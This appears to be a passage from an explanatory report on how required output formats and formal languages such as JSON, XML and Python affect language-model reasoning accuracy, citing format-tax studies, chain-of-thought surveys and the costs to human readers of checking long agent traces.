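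### The dispute over JSON

The debate about how much a required format harms a model's performance began with JSON, a format for data, not a language for reasoning. Many programs need a model's output in JSON. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), from researchers at the software company Appier, reported that strict formats could make models worse at reasoning but better at choosing from a fixed list. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash improved markedly on one such selection task when it had to answer in JSON.

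Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that specializes in making models follow formats. A third party, writing in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* on dylancastillo.co, found the reply convincing. According to that article, .txt showed that, for one small Llama model, the apparent losses came mostly from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and misuse of another model to extract the answers. But the article doesn't conclude that formats are harmless.

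Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, ran a much larger test, with ten models and four formats. They separated two possible causes of the loss. Asking for a format gives the model an extra job while it reasons. Enforcing the format, by ruling out any next word that would break it, may also push the model away from what it would otherwise have written. The table shows the average change for seven of the models on mathematics, science and logic questions, compared with answering freely:

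| Model | Format requested, points | Format also enforced, points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first three are open models, which anyone can download, and all six open models in the study lost accuracy on average. Most of the loss came from the request to use a format. Of the 39 combinations of open model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it before any enforcement. Models usually wrote less when they had to use a format, and were most likely to lose a correct answer when their output length changed a lot.

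The newer commercial models lost no accuracy when asked to use a format. But when software enforced XML, a format that puts labels around pieces of text, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. The model had filled the space for the answer with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". Enforcing JSON caused no such problem, and the researchers suspect that the model's format training had focused on JSON.

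If so, familiarity matters, and a new domain-specific language would be at a disadvantage. Codex's trouble with Datalog, described earlier, also suggests this. But neither result measures how much worse today's leading models reason in a rare language than in Python. Lee and colleagues also warn against applying their results to code, where the language's rules can help a model get the answer right, not just change how the answer looks.

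### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Models recover most of the lost accuracy if they can finish reasoning before they use the format. Lee and colleagues had the open models answer freely and then convert the answer to the format in a second call. Accuracy was significantly better than with the format alone in 42 of 72 comparisons and worse in two. Letting the models think privately before answering helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11.

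*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics, whether the format was JSON or a tool call. It attributes the loss to making a model write formatted text before it has finished reasoning. Models with spare capacity could reason and format at the same time, while weaker ones lost a lot.

*CRANE* (2025) lets a model switch back and forth within one answer. The model reasons in prose until it writes an opening marker. From there, the software allows only text that fits the formal grammar, until the model writes a closing marker. For the pens problem, the output might be:

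```
Three boxes of 12, less the broken ones, is << 3 * 12 - 5 >>
```

Only the part between the markers has to be a valid expression. According to Lee and colleagues, the CRANE paper also proves that a model can compute much less if the grammar allows only a limited set of answers and no intermediate steps. The model then has to find the answer in a single pass through its layers.

These methods protect accuracy by moving the reasoning back into prose, which defeats the purpose if the formal text was meant to be the reasoning. That matters less when an interpreter runs the formal text to produce the answer.

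### Planning and execution

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, explain where a formal language is most likely to repay its cost. They divide the solution of a formal problem into two stages:

```
S = f(question)      Planning: turn the question into a formal expression
answer = solve(S)    Execution: work out the expression
```

"To CoT or not to CoT?" compiles 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Writing out a chain of thought (CoT) raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. In the paper's own tests on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

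In 2024, a chain of thought mainly helped models with execution. They carried out a formal plan better when they wrote out the steps than when they answered immediately, but handing the plan to a solver worked better still.

Results from Chen and colleagues with Codex and GPT-4 showed that newer models have narrowed that gap on easy arithmetic. The gap has barely changed on puzzles about the order of objects, where Logic-LM led prose by 12.3 points with GPT-4 in 2023 and by 12.1 with GPT-5.4 in 2026, although different groups ran the two tests. Neither comparison includes a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may be smaller for the strongest models.

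The gap between reasoning in prose and reasoning with Python is unlikely to close completely, because some calculations are too long to write out. Lin and Xu point out that a program can check ten million numbers with a loop of a few dozen tokens, while a model working in prose would have to write millions of steps. Their model also did better with Python on problems that depended more on finding an idea than on heavy computation.

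### The trade-off by task

The balance depends on how much of the work a machine can check and how much the language forces the model to leave out.

| Task | What a restricted language offers a reader | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Exact results, and a program to rerun with other numbers | Little with current models |
| Following explicit rules | A check that the model applied every rule | Translation errors, especially where the text leaves something unsaid |
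| Planning a series of actions | A check that each action is possible and that the plan reaches its goal | Someone must first describe the actions and their effects |
| Open-ended judgement | A list of the factors the model says it considered | Worse writing, and no good place for doubts |
| Long agent work | Firm limits on actions, and a log of them | The agent's intentions, if code replaces its prose |

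For school arithmetic, both the gain to readers and the loss to the model are now small, since strong models rarely get the sums wrong. Readers gain more as the amount of computation grows, because they can read a loop that checks 10,000 cases but couldn't check them all by hand.

When a task has explicit rules, a format sometimes helps the model as well as the reader. GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on logic puzzles rose by 13.5 points when it had to answer in JSON, and Lee and colleagues think the template made it apply the clues more reliably. On the contracts discussed earlier, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less accurate when a solver worked from its formulas.

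Planning suits a formal language about as well as mathematics does. *VeryTrace* (2026) puts reasoning into a small formal language, then has ordinary programs check what they can and language models check the rest. Its gains were largest in mathematics and planning, and smaller for questions about family relationships, where language models did most of the checking because the difficulty was in the meaning of the text.

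A formal language helps least with open-ended questions. Sprague and colleagues give the example of asking where on a river someone could hold a cup upright and catch water on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall, and there is no agreed formal system for deriving it. A model could write `catches_water(waterfall)`, but a reader would learn no more from that than from the word "waterfall". Even a format meant for documents can make a model's writing worse. When Lee and colleagues asked for essays and other writing in LaTeX, a typesetting language, the quality score of one small Qwen model fell from 51.5% to 37.8%. Most of the loss remained after they removed the LaTeX commands, so the writing itself was worse.

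Overseers most need help with long agent tasks, but evidence about how well people read traces of that length is scarcest. A workflow can prevent an agent from making a payment without approval, however long the job takes, but the time needed to read the whole trace grows with its length. The students in the study by Zhou and colleagues took about a minute to check a pseudo-code solution with four to seven steps, or roughly 11 seconds per step, and missed the faulty step a fifth of the time. At that rate, a trace of 1,000 steps would take about three hours to check. For work of that length, a formal language would help mainly by letting software check the routine steps and pick out the few that a person should read.
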